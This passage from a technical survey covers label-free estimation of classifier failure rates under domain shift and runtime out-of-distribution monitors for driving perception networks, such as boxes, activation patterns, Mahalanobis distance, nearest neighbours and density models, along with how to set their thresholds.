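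All of these images came from the same collection, so mainly the mix of conditions changed. On two other collections of driving images, JAAD and Cityscapes, the errors were around 10 points, and the smallest was 5, for pedestrians in the road in JAAD. The grid underestimated recall in JAAD and overestimated it in Cityscapes, and overestimating is the more dangerous mistake. A bright German street and a bright American one fall into the same cell even if the cameras were different, so g(c) need not be the same for both.

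### The 2022 experiments

Embeddings could reflect a change of camera that a label such as "bright city street" does not describe. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on three tasks.

- Pedestrians: they built maps with crops from Berkeley Deep Drive and made predictions for Cityscapes, filmed by day in fair weather in 50 German cities, and for JAAD, filmed mostly by day in clear weather in North America and Europe.
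- Skin lesions: they built maps with HAM10000 and made predictions for ISIC, a collection with more varied colours.
- Animals and objects: they built maps with STL10, which has only daytime photographs, and made predictions for CODaN, which includes night images, and for CIFAR-10, whose images have a third of STL10's resolution in each direction.

They trained VGG, AlexNet and DenseNet networks for every task, which gave 15 predictions. For DenseNet on JAAD, the map predicted a failure rate of 10%, or 21% if every unknown image failed. The actual rate was 12%.

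The pedestrian experiments don't test a classifier on night or bad weather absent from its training data, because Berkeley Deep Drive already contains both and the two new collections mostly show fair, bright conditions. Only the animal experiments go from daytime images to a set that includes night images, so they most closely match the night drive in the first section.

#### Best in 13 of 15

The paper claims the best available predictions in 13 of the 15 cases. The only other method with published scores was the Context Subspace, which couldn't be used in the six animal cases because those images had no labelled features. In the other nine, the map's predictions were better in seven cases, once by only 0.985 to 0.984, and worse in two, both with DenseNet.

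These results also count unknown images as correct. When O'Brien and colleagues took the more cautious approach of counting them as failures, the map did better in three comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five. But unlike the Context Subspace, it did not need the class shares and feature distributions of the new domain.

The scores themselves are unusual. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated from decisions about individual images. Here it compares two overall rates. The paper gives no formula, but its numbers fit

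F1 = 2 min(c, ĉ) / (c + ĉ),

where c is the actual share of correct outputs and ĉ is the predicted share. For DenseNet on JAAD, c is 0.88 and ĉ is 0.90, which gives 0.989. The published score is 0.987, and rounding accounts for the difference.

This measure gives high scores even to poor predictions. If a network fails on 10% of images, a prediction of 2% is too low by a factor of five but still scores 0.957. Predicting no failures would score between 0.891 and 0.958 in the six animal cases. The map, with unknown images counted as correct, scored between 0.901 and 0.959, and it never beat the no-failure prediction by more than 0.01.

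The paper gives most of the failure rates only as bar charts, but they can be approximated from the scores. Each cell below gives the predicted failure rate, counting unknown images as correct, followed by the actual rate.

| New domain | VGG | AlexNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (pedestrians) | 5% / 7% | 8% / 11% | 16% / 24% |
| JAAD (pedestrians) | 3% / 6% | 7% / 10% | 10% / 12% |
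| ISIC (skin lesions) | 10% / 21% | 17% / 22% | 12% / 41% |
| CODaN (animals) | 0% / 10% | 2% / 20% | 1% / 12% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals) | 0% / 8% | 2% / 15% | 0% / 10% |

All 15 predictions are too low. Five of the six pedestrian predictions are within about three percentage points of the actual failure rate, which is close enough to be useful. In the animal cases, the map predicted almost no failures in the tested regions, but the networks failed on 8% to 20% of the images.

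Counting unknown images as failures helps most where the shift is large. For AlexNet, it raises the predicted failure rate from 2% to the correct 15% on CIFAR-10, but from 7% to about 22% on JAAD, where the actual rate is 10%. An engineer without labels can't tell which case applies, so the prediction should be the whole range between the two estimates. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest using the share of unknown images to judge whether a network has been tested enough for the new domain.

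They report that the actual rate lay within the predicted range everywhere except for VGG on animals. AlexNet on CODaN seems to be another exception. The map predicted 2% failures and 15% unknown, giving an upper limit of 17%, but the actual rate was 20%. Even if every unknown image failed, failures inside the tested regions must have made up another 5% of all images, compared with the predicted 2%. The formula assumes that the error rate within regions stays the same, but here it had risen.

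### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Better regions can't remove the need for an assumption of this kind. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even someone who knows exactly how labelled data are distributed in the old domain, and how unlabelled images are distributed in the new one, can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift determines the probability of each label for each new image. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new domain.

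Suppose that the new crops divide equally between leaves A and B of the two-leaf map, with none outside. If the error rate in each leaf is unchanged, the failure rate is 21.5%. But perhaps the new streets simply have more pedestrians, who look the same as before and whom the classifier misses just as often. Pedestrians made up 17.6% of the test crops, and a share of 55.5% would also divide the crops equally between the leaves. The failure rate would then be 26%. The leaf counts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which rate is right.

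Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work for every shift. The useful way to compare estimators is therefore to ask whether their assumptions hold on the road, and whether anyone would notice if those assumptions failed.

### Three alternatives to a map

#### Confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed a simple estimator, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. The predicted failure rate is the share of new images below the same threshold. If a classifier made 52 errors on 500 test crops, the threshold would be just above the 52nd lowest confidence. If 180 of 1,000 new crops fell below it, the predicted failure rate would be 18%. The crops below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong, as long as the number below the threshold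 matches the number of errors in both domains.

On new photographs of the ImageNet classes, this method's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for estimates based on average confidence. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the errors were 3.9 and 11.9 points. The figures are for a version that measures confidence by entropy, after calibration on the original domain. The method did much worse when familiar classes included new kinds of object, with average errors between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four datasets, though the rival methods did even worse.

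If the night crop in the first section contains a pedestrian, the classifier's 98% confidence is probably above the threshold, so the miss would count as a correct prediction. An embedding map might at least mark the crop as unknown. However, using confidence doesn't require a decision tree or a choice of boundary.

#### Distances between datasets

Another approach measures how far the new set of images is from the old one, for example by comparing the mean and spread of their embeddings. Engineers collect several labelled datasets, or make them by corrupting images, and fit a line that relates distance to accuracy. They can then use the line to predict accuracy at a new distance. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) extends this approach by treating how to build the predictor as a learning problem.

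The line holds only for shifts like those used to fit it. Garg and colleagues fitted one on shifts that involved the same kinds of object as in training, using the drop in average confidence as the distance, and then applied it to shifts that involved new kinds of object. Fitting the line reduced the average error of the estimates from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but average thresholded confidence got 10.2 without any labelled examples of shifts. Unlike the leaves of a map, a single distance also doesn't show a carmaker which images cause the failures.

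#### Agreement between models

If two networks give different answers for an image, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is the share of images on which they give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels. But in a new domain, networks can make the same mistakes, so the disagreement rate can be far below the error rate.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) predicted accuracy in a new domain without labels by comparing many networks. For many shifts, a plot of each network's accuracy in the new domain against its accuracy in the old one is close to a line. When this happens, they found, agreement between pairs of networks also lies close to a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so they could estimate the line from unlabelled images and use it to predict a network's accuracy in the new domain from its known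 accuracy in the old one.

The lines are straight only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line was

Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.870 × Φ⁻¹(old) − 0.239.

A network with 95% accuracy on clear images would have a predicted accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

Where the lines held, the predictions were off by 2 points or less on average. Both lines broke down for tissue images from different hospitals and for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. Because the agreement line can be checked with unlabelled data, engineers could have seen that the prediction was unreliable in these cases. No similar warning exists when the error rates within a map's regions change. The method also requires training many networks. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 for most shifts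 and 50 for one. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) confirms that neither line holds in every case, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models.

A more cautious method deliberately trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the first in the old domain and disagree with it in the new one. The greatest disagreement that the critic can achieve leads to an upper limit on the error rate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains the catch: the limit is valid only if the critic's disagreement is at least as large as that of the true labels. These limits can also be too pessimistic to be useful where the two domains overlap, a problem that *ODD* (2025) reduces. (Its title has nothing to do with operational design domains.)

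### Where these methods stood in 2025 and 2026

Most of the results above are for classifiers, but a car needs to locate objects as well as classify them. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, tried to predict detectors' mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on both. They used several image collections, including Berkeley Deep Drive, Cityscapes and KITTI, and fitted each method to altered versions of all but one, then tested it on the one left out. Predictions based on average thresholded confidence were off by an average of 9.2 points for vehicles and 6.6 for pedestrians. These errors are large relative to the true scores, many of which were below 40.

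Their own method reduced them to 4.6 and 3.6. Detectors normally propose many overlapping boxes and discard all but the most confident, and Yoo and colleagues found useful information in the discarded boxes. Several confident boxes around the same object suggest that the detection is correct. A weak box with even weaker ones in the same place suggests that the detector is repeatedly proposing something that isn't an object. O'Brien and colleagues think an embedding map would also work for object detection, but they tested theirs only on classification.

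*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also avoids labels, by altering each image and measuring whether the detector's boxes stay in place. On KITTI and another dataset, the score had over 90% "congruence" with measures that use labels. It is meant for monitoring and comparing detectors, and ranking them well doesn't provide a failure rate. Some of the evidence on agreement between models is also about ranking. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of these estimators, found that agreement had rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 with performance on two shifted datasets, even though the networks' confidence was badly calibrated there.

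Estimating the failure rate for one class is harder than estimating overall accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrated confidence separately for each class and combined several confidence scores. In one of their three classification tasks, they trained on HAM10000, the source of O'Brien's skin-lesion maps, and predicted performance on collections from seven other sources. Across the three tasks, their estimates had an average error of 3.1 points for accuracy but 15.8 points for recall within each class. The error in recall matters more for safety because recall determines how many melanomas or pedestrians a network misses.

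Changes in how common each class is also remain a problem. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that agreement was a good guide for choosing between networks when the classes of blood cell were equally common, but did not test it when they were not. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with a method that takes the class shares from the training data. The error of average confidence depended more on shifts in the detector's predicted labels, but the other method would presumably become less accurate if the true shares changed.

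Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues accept that performance is "not identifiable in general without assumptions", and recommend labelling a small sample from the new domain if the shift is severe. Such a sample can give a range almost as narrow as the map's. If a carmaker labelled 100 random crops and found 12 failures, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 20%. The map's range for DenseNet on JAAD, with no labels from the new domain, was 10% to 21%, but it relies on the assumption that error rates within regions stay the same.

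## Other boundaries around familiar data: boxes, distances and densities

An embedding map needs labelled test images to estimate the failure rate in each of its regions. A monitor that only checks whether an image is familiar doesn't need failure rates, so developers can build it from the training images, which are usually far more numerous. Such a monitor can enclose the embeddings of familiar images in a shape, measure how far a new embedding is from them, or estimate how dense they are around it.

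### Boxes around each class

The simplest enclosure is a single box. It resembles a tested region in an embedding map, but it comes from the training images, limits every coordinate i and widens each range by a small margin δ:

m_i = min φ_i(x) − δ, M_i = max φ_i(x) + δ

The monitor rejects a new image if any coordinate of its embedding falls outside the range for that coordinate. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that such a box can also help to prove that a network is safe. Proving that no possible image leads to a dangerous output is usually infeasible. It is much easier to prove that no vector inside the box does, because the proof involves only the layers after the embedding. The guarantee then holds for every image the monitor accepts.

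One box around all the classes would contain a lot of empty space. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, therefore give each class several boxes:

1. Run the training images of one class through the network and collect their vectors at a chosen layer, leaving out images that the network misclassified.
2. Sort the vectors into groups with k-means, which places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Increase k until another group no longer makes the groups much tighter.
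3. Draw the smallest box around each group.

The network predicts a class for each new image, and the monitor accepts the prediction if the image's vector lies in one of that class's boxes. If the network predicts "car" but the vector lies only in a box for trucks, the monitor rejects the prediction.

A box in d dimensions takes 2d numbers to store, no matter how many training images it encloses, and checking an image against it takes at most 2d comparisons. On a laptop, the monitor took less than a millisecond per image even when it covered several layers.

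Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction. Octagons are boxes with extra diagonal limits for each pair of coordinates, so they can cut off empty corners like the one that contained the foggy crop in the section on embedding maps. But octagons need about 33 million limits for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

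When a vector falls outside every box, the network is responding in a way it never did on the images used to build the monitor. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of object can also produce a vector inside a box, so a vector there doesn't prove that the object is familiar. They suggest running a different detector alongside the monitor.

Boxes also reject too many ordinary images when there are many coordinates, because each coordinate adds another range that an image can fall outside. The leaves of an embedding map have the same problem. With 1,000 training images in a class and 4,096 coordinates, an ordinary image would fall outside about eight ranges on average, or about four for ReLU outputs, which can't fall below zero. Henzinger and colleagues monitored much smaller layers, but still had to enlarge the boxes by 10% for German traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000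 images per class. For digits, enlarging them by 9% removed every false alarm. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes another remedy, which is to reject an image only if it falls outside more than a set number of ranges. However, an image with one very extreme coordinate would then pass.

### Patterns of active neurons

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, keep a simpler record of whether each ReLU neuron is on (its output is above zero) or off. A layer of 40 neurons therefore gives a pattern of 40 bits. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all the training images that the network classified correctly. It accepts a new prediction if the image's pattern differs in at most γ positions from a pattern stored for the predicted class. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, 821 patterns are close enough to each stored pattern to be accepted,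 including the stored pattern itself.

The choice of γ makes a large difference. Their digit classifier made 119 errors on 10,000 validation images, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| γ | Images rejected | Errors among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |

Accepting patterns that differ in two positions removes 94% of the false alarms, but the monitor then catches only 16% of the errors instead of 69%.

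The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions, and checking an input's pattern takes at most one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers Cheng and colleagues watch only the neurons that most influence the output. The practical limit can be lower. When Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory at 8 GB. The 2023 tutorial describes a later version that stores the patterns in an ordinary array instead and compares the input's pattern with all of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

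Unlike a box, a set of patterns can reveal an unfamiliar combination of familiar values if the combination changes which neurons are on. But a pattern doesn't record how strongly each neuron responds, so outputs of 0.1 and 100 produce the same pattern. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the neuron's output is in. With suitable intervals, this method includes the box as a special case.

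### Why a convex hull rejects nearly everything

Balestriero and colleagues use a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball to explain why a convex hull would exclude nearly every new image. A new point is likely to fall inside the hull of N earlier points only if N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. In 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

One reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point is therefore likely to lie further out than all the earlier ones in some direction. A hull sets a limit in every direction, whereas a box sets limits only along the axes.

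Images vary in only tens of independent ways, but this low intrinsic dimension doesn't make their hull usable, because the image manifold is curved. The number of points needed for the hull to be likely to contain a new one depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A corkscrew, for example, is one-dimensional, but no flat sheet contains it, and its hull is a solid shape. Balestriero and colleagues tested points along a one-dimensional curve that winds through d dimensions, and the number needed still grew exponentially with d.

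The same happens with real images. In pixel space, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images falls exponentially as more pixels are included. For embeddings, Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected coordinates from the 512-number vectors of a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet. With ten coordinates, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull of a million training images, but this fell to 26% with 20 coordinates and 1% with 30. A monitor that used this hull with 30 coordinates would reject 99% of ordinary images. If there are more coordinates than images, the hull is flat, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* concludes that it is not worth computing.

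Engineers can't rely on a plot to check whether a point is inside the hull, either. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions to the corners of a hypercube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but the plots make corners look as if they are inside it.

An image's distance to the hull may be more informative than whether it is inside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* reports that test images are much closer to the hull than random data would be.

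### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose the training embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0, variances 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations 2 and 0.5), and observed ranges ±4 and ±1. The distance of a point (a, b) is then √(a²/4 + b²/0.25).

| Point | Mahalanobis distance | Inside the box? |
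|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | yes |
| (0, 1.5) | 3.0 | no |
| (3.8, 0.95) | 2.7 | yes |
| (4.2, 0) | 2.1 | no |

The point (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 1.5) in ordinary distance but half as far in Mahalanobis distance, because the data vary four times as much along the first axis as along the second. If the data follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.45 accepts 95% of familiar points. The monitor would then reject the corner point (3.8, 0.95), which the box accepts, and accept (4.2, 0), which the box rejects. Both of the corner point's coordinates are within the observed range, but they are rarely so extreme at once.

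The general formula for the squared distance to class c is

d_c(x)² = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean embedding of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. All the classes share one Σ, and the monitor uses the distance to the nearest class mean.

The covariance matrix lets the monitor detect unusual combinations, such as the foggy crop's high brightness and weak contrast. If brightness and contrast both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1.5, 1.5) is at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the mean, but (1.5, −1.5) is at 6.7.

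The inverse Σ⁻¹ exists only if the embeddings vary in every direction, which they can't do if there are fewer images than coordinates. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) scales the embeddings to length 1 and adds 0.00001 to every variance so that the inverse exists. Because the added variance is so small, the monitor is very sensitive to a coordinate that never varied in training. If that coordinate moves by 0.1 in a new image, the squared distance rises by 1,000, while a decision-tree map would miss the change.

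The distance is harder to interpret when the embeddings don't fit the formula's assumption that each class is normally distributed with the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this assumption in *Mahalanobis++* on SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024-number embeddings. If the assumption held, embeddings of the same class would all have nearly the same length, but their lengths varied widely, both within classes and between them. Longer embeddings received larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short embeddings with small distances, so the monitor accepted many of them. It might accept a nearly black crop from an unlit road for the same reason.

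Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before calculating the means, the covariance and the distances. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the original distance on SwinV2-B accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Normalization reduced this to 31.3%. They also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images on each of three networks. The original distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of them, and the normalized distance failed none.

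### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbours score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. As *Catalyst* (2026) describes it, the monitor stores the embedding of every training image, finds the k closest to the new one, and averages their distances:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(x_j)‖, summed over the k nearest training images x_j.

Nearest-neighbour methods work even when the embeddings of familiar data form crescents or separate clusters. Many versions first scale the embeddings to length 1, so ordinary distance and the angle between embeddings give the same neighbours.

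*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes variants that also use the predicted class. One searches only among training images of that class. Another, the Trust Score, divides the distance to the nearest image of any other class by the distance to the nearest image of the predicted class. A low ratio suggests the prediction is wrong. But an image far from everything can have a ratio near 1, like one halfway between two familiar classes, so the Trust Score isn't a good measure of unfamiliarity.

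The main drawback is the memory required. According to *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a monitor for a ResNet-50 classifier has to store 1,281,167 ImageNet embeddings, which take nearly 20 GiB, and each search takes 16 milliseconds. That may be fast enough for one image, but searching for 20 crops in turn would take about a third of a second. Storing each number in two bytes would reduce the memory to about 5 GiB. An approximate search is much faster. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) used one and found that computing the embedding took most of the time, about 0.05 seconds per image on a laptop with the foundation model DINOv2. A monitor that reuses the classifier's embedding doesn't have to compute a separate one.

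Rare training images can cause false alarms or missed detections, depending on k. If only 20 training crops come from dusk and k is 50, at least 30 of a dusk crop's neighbours must come from other conditions, so it may look unfamiliar even though dusk is in the training domain. With a small k, a few odd training images can make the space around them look familiar. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) moves extreme stored embeddings closer to the centre, which improves detection but could make rare but legitimate images look less familiar.

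### Distance from a fitted plane

Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, fit a flat surface to the training embeddings and measure how far a new embedding is from it. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds the k directions that account for most of the variation. If V is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the distance is

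r(x) = ‖φ(x) − VVᵀφ(x)‖.

In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate accounts for 94% of the variance. With k = 1, the surface is therefore the horizontal axis, and a point's distance from it is the size of the point's second coordinate. This distance is 0 for (3, 0), 1.5 for (0, 1.5) and 0.95 for the corner point. It is also 0 for (300, 0), because the score doesn't measure how far a point has moved along the surface. Sjögren and Trygg also tested the complementary score, a Mahalanobis distance within the surface.

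The surface needs enough directions, k, to cover ordinary variation, which would otherwise count as unfamiliar. But if k equals the number of coordinates, the surface fills the space and every distance is zero. Sjögren and Trygg got the most consistent results when the surface explained 99% of the variance.

On average, the distance to the surface performed best in their experiments, but its advantage over plain softmax confidence was not statistically significant. In one experiment, they trained a clothing classifier without any shoes. Most distance methods then separated shoes from familiar clothing with an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.95 (1 is perfect). For handwritten digits the area was only 0.61 to 0.73, although a person would find digits much stranger than shoes in a clothing collection.

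The flat surface is also a crude model of a curved manifold. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* therefore transforms the embeddings nonlinearly before measuring the same kind of error. This method needs less than 100 MiB and 1 millisecond per image on the ImageNet task where nearest neighbours needed nearly 20 GiB.

### Fitting a density

A density model estimates how concentrated the familiar embeddings are at each point, and the monitor rejects images whose embeddings fall where the density is low. A Gaussian mixture adds several normal distributions together:

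p(z) = Σ π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j),

where z is an embedding and π_j is the weight of component j. With a single component, low density is the same as a large Mahalanobis distance. With several, each can have its own covariance matrix, so the model can represent one compact class and one spread-out class.

Those matrices take a lot of data to estimate. For 1,024-number embeddings, each has about 525,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. According to Müller and Hein, mixtures have worked on small datasets when the network's training was changed, but attempts to use them with already trained ImageNet networks have failed.

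A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary instead of a full density. It calculates

f(z) = Σ α_i exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / w²) − ρ

and accepts the image if f(z) is at least zero. Each stored training embedding z_i contributes a bump of width w and height α_i, and the boundary follows the line where the bumps add up to ρ. Most of the heights are zero, so the monitor needs to store only the remaining embeddings, called support vectors. A setting ν limits the share of training embeddings outside the boundary, and the support vectors make up at least the same share. With 50,000 training images and ν = 5%, there are at least 2,500.

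The width w is difficult to choose. If the bumps are too narrow, the boundary closes tightly around each training image and the monitor rejects ordinary new images. If they are too wide, the boundary encloses large gaps between training images, where unfamiliar images may fall. Testing on additional familiar images can show that w is too small, but only unfamiliar images can show that it is too large.

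A normalizing flow is an invertible network g, trained to turn the familiar embeddings into vectors with a standard normal distribution. The density of an embedding is

log p(z) = log N(g(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|,

where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of g, and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space. The monitor stores only the weights of g and passes each embedding through it once. Because g is invertible, its output must have as many dimensions as its input. Embeddings occupy a very thin part of their space, so g has to stretch the thin directions enormously, which can make training unstable.

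An embedding can have high density and still be atypical. In a standard normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it. An input that g maps to the centre would get the best possible score despite being unlike any training image. A monitor can guard against this by also rejecting unusually high densities. Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness near a class mean, so rejecting unusually small distances would help there too.

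The following estimates assume a classifier with two classes, 50,000 training images, embeddings of 1,024 numbers and four bytes per stored number. They exclude the resources needed to compute the embedding.

| Method | Memory | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Three boxes per class | 0.05 MB | 6,000 comparisons |
| On/off patterns in an array | 6.4 MB | up to 51 million bit comparisons |
| Fitted plane, k = 100 | 0.4 MB | 0.2 million multiplications |
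| Mahalanobis distance | 4 MB | 1 million multiplications |
| One-class support vector machine, ν = 5% | at least 10 MB | at least 2.6 million multiplications |
| Gaussian mixture with ten components | 42 MB | 10 million multiplications |
| k-nearest neighbours, exact search | 205 MB | 51 million multiplications |

### Choosing a threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, so someone must choose a threshold for rejecting an image. The usual choice is the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images that were not used to build the monitor. Sjögren and Trygg express each score as a percentile. If a crop is further from the plane than 980 of 1,000 validation images, only 2% of familiar images are at least as far away. Training images would give a misleading threshold. With nearest neighbours, for example, each training image is its own closest neighbour, at distance zero.

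Another approach is to calculate the threshold from an assumed distribution. In a normal distribution, 99.7% of values are within three standard deviations of the mean. Extreme values can be much more common in real embeddings, so the 2023 tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that at least 88.9% of values are within three standard deviations, and guaranteeing 99.7% would require about 18 standard deviations. Few unfamiliar images would fall outside such wide limits, so the percentile is usually more practical.

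The accuracy of a percentile threshold depends on how many independent validation images are used to set it. With 1,000 images, a threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar images could easily reject anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%. If developers want at most one false alarm in 10,000 images, they need far more than 10,000 validation images, and consecutive frames from one drive are too similar to count as independent.

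The false alarms may also be concentrated in one class. Suppose the monitor rejects 50 of 1,000 validation crops, or 5%. If 50 of the 1,000 crops contain pedestrians and ten of those are rejected, the monitor is rejecting 20% of the pedestrian crops. For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that the images rejected at the 95% threshold came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. After normalization they came from 728 classes, which suggests that the false alarms were spread more evenly. A separate threshold for each class would also help, if there are enough images to set it.

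Familiar images are enough to set a threshold for all the distance and density methods above. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that Mahalanobis++ has no settings to tune besides this threshold. For on/off patterns, Cheng and colleagues (2018) also needed labels, because they increased γ until the network had misclassified a large share of the rejected validation images.

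The original version of Mahalanobis distance for neural networks required OOD examples. It combined distances from several layers and used known OOD images to set each layer's weight. Sjögren and Trygg used a single layer to avoid needing OOD images, and their version performed worse than they expected. The tutorial describes another early detector that goes further, training a separate classifier on both familiar and OOD images.

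Settings chosen for one kind of OOD image may not suit another. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) mixed CIFAR-10 test images with an equal number of outliers and looked for the threshold at which accuracy on the accepted images returned to its original level. With a VGG network and a score based on softmax confidence, the monitor could accept 45% of the mixture when the outliers were small photographs, 47% when they were house numbers, and only 8% when they were random noise. A threshold on distance rather than softmax confidence could fail in the same way if it were tuned on particular outliers.

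### Distance methods in 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein compared scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of unfamiliar images from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. These are the average shares of unfamiliar images that each score accepted as familiar (FPR95), so lower is better. ViM combines the distance from a fitted plane with the logits.

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
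| k-nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Normalization improved the Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ outperformed every other score for 30 of them. Even with its best network, though, Mahalanobis++ accepted 17.7% of the unfamiliar images.

Some of those images may have been familiar. Müller and Hein note that most of the OpenOOD collections contain some objects from the ImageNet classes. If 10% of a collection were familiar, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 9.5%. On NINCO, which has been cleaned of such images, normalization helped more, by an average of 10.9 percentage points compared with 7.6 across all five collections. All five test for new kinds of object, so the results don't show how well these scores would detect fog or darkness.

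*RankOOD* (2025) reports results that put the older methods in the opposite order. In a table that includes NINCO and other OpenOOD collections, plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.619 for unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.747 for very different ones, while softmax confidence has 0.833 and 0.901.

Differences between networks could explain much of the disagreement. Müller and Hein's comparison included a ResNet-50 trained to give images of the same class similar embeddings. For this network, plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of unfamiliar images, compared with 54.0% for softmax confidence. Normalization reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 44.5%. For a large vision transformer whose embedding lengths were already well behaved, plain Mahalanobis distance accepted only 21.0%, and normalization raised this to 23.9%.

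*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) links this variation to the familiar embeddings' local intrinsic dimension and to how quickly the variance within a class falls from its widest direction to its narrowest. It also proposes a compromise between keeping and discarding the embeddings' lengths, with a parameter β that controls how strongly to rescale them. Developers can choose β using only familiar images. In most settings this worked better than a fixed normalization, and it sometimes came close to the best value chosen with OOD images.

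## Which network's embedding to map

Every boundary described so far depends on which network supplies the embeddings. The obvious choice is the perception model, whose outputs the car uses. It already computes an embedding for each image, so monitoring it adds little computation, and an unusual embedding means the model's last layer is receiving unusual inputs. The alternative is to run a separate vision foundation model on the same image and map its embeddings.

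A foundation model is trained on a much wider range of images than the perception model, so its embeddings usually preserve more of what an image contains. Engineers can also use one when a supplier keeps the perception model's internals secret. But its embeddings depend only on the image, so every familiarity score would stay the same if the carmaker replaced the perception model with a worse one trained on the same data.

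### Feature collapse

A classifier is trained only to separate its classes, so it can discard information that doesn't help with this and give very different images almost the same embedding. Researchers call this feature collapse.

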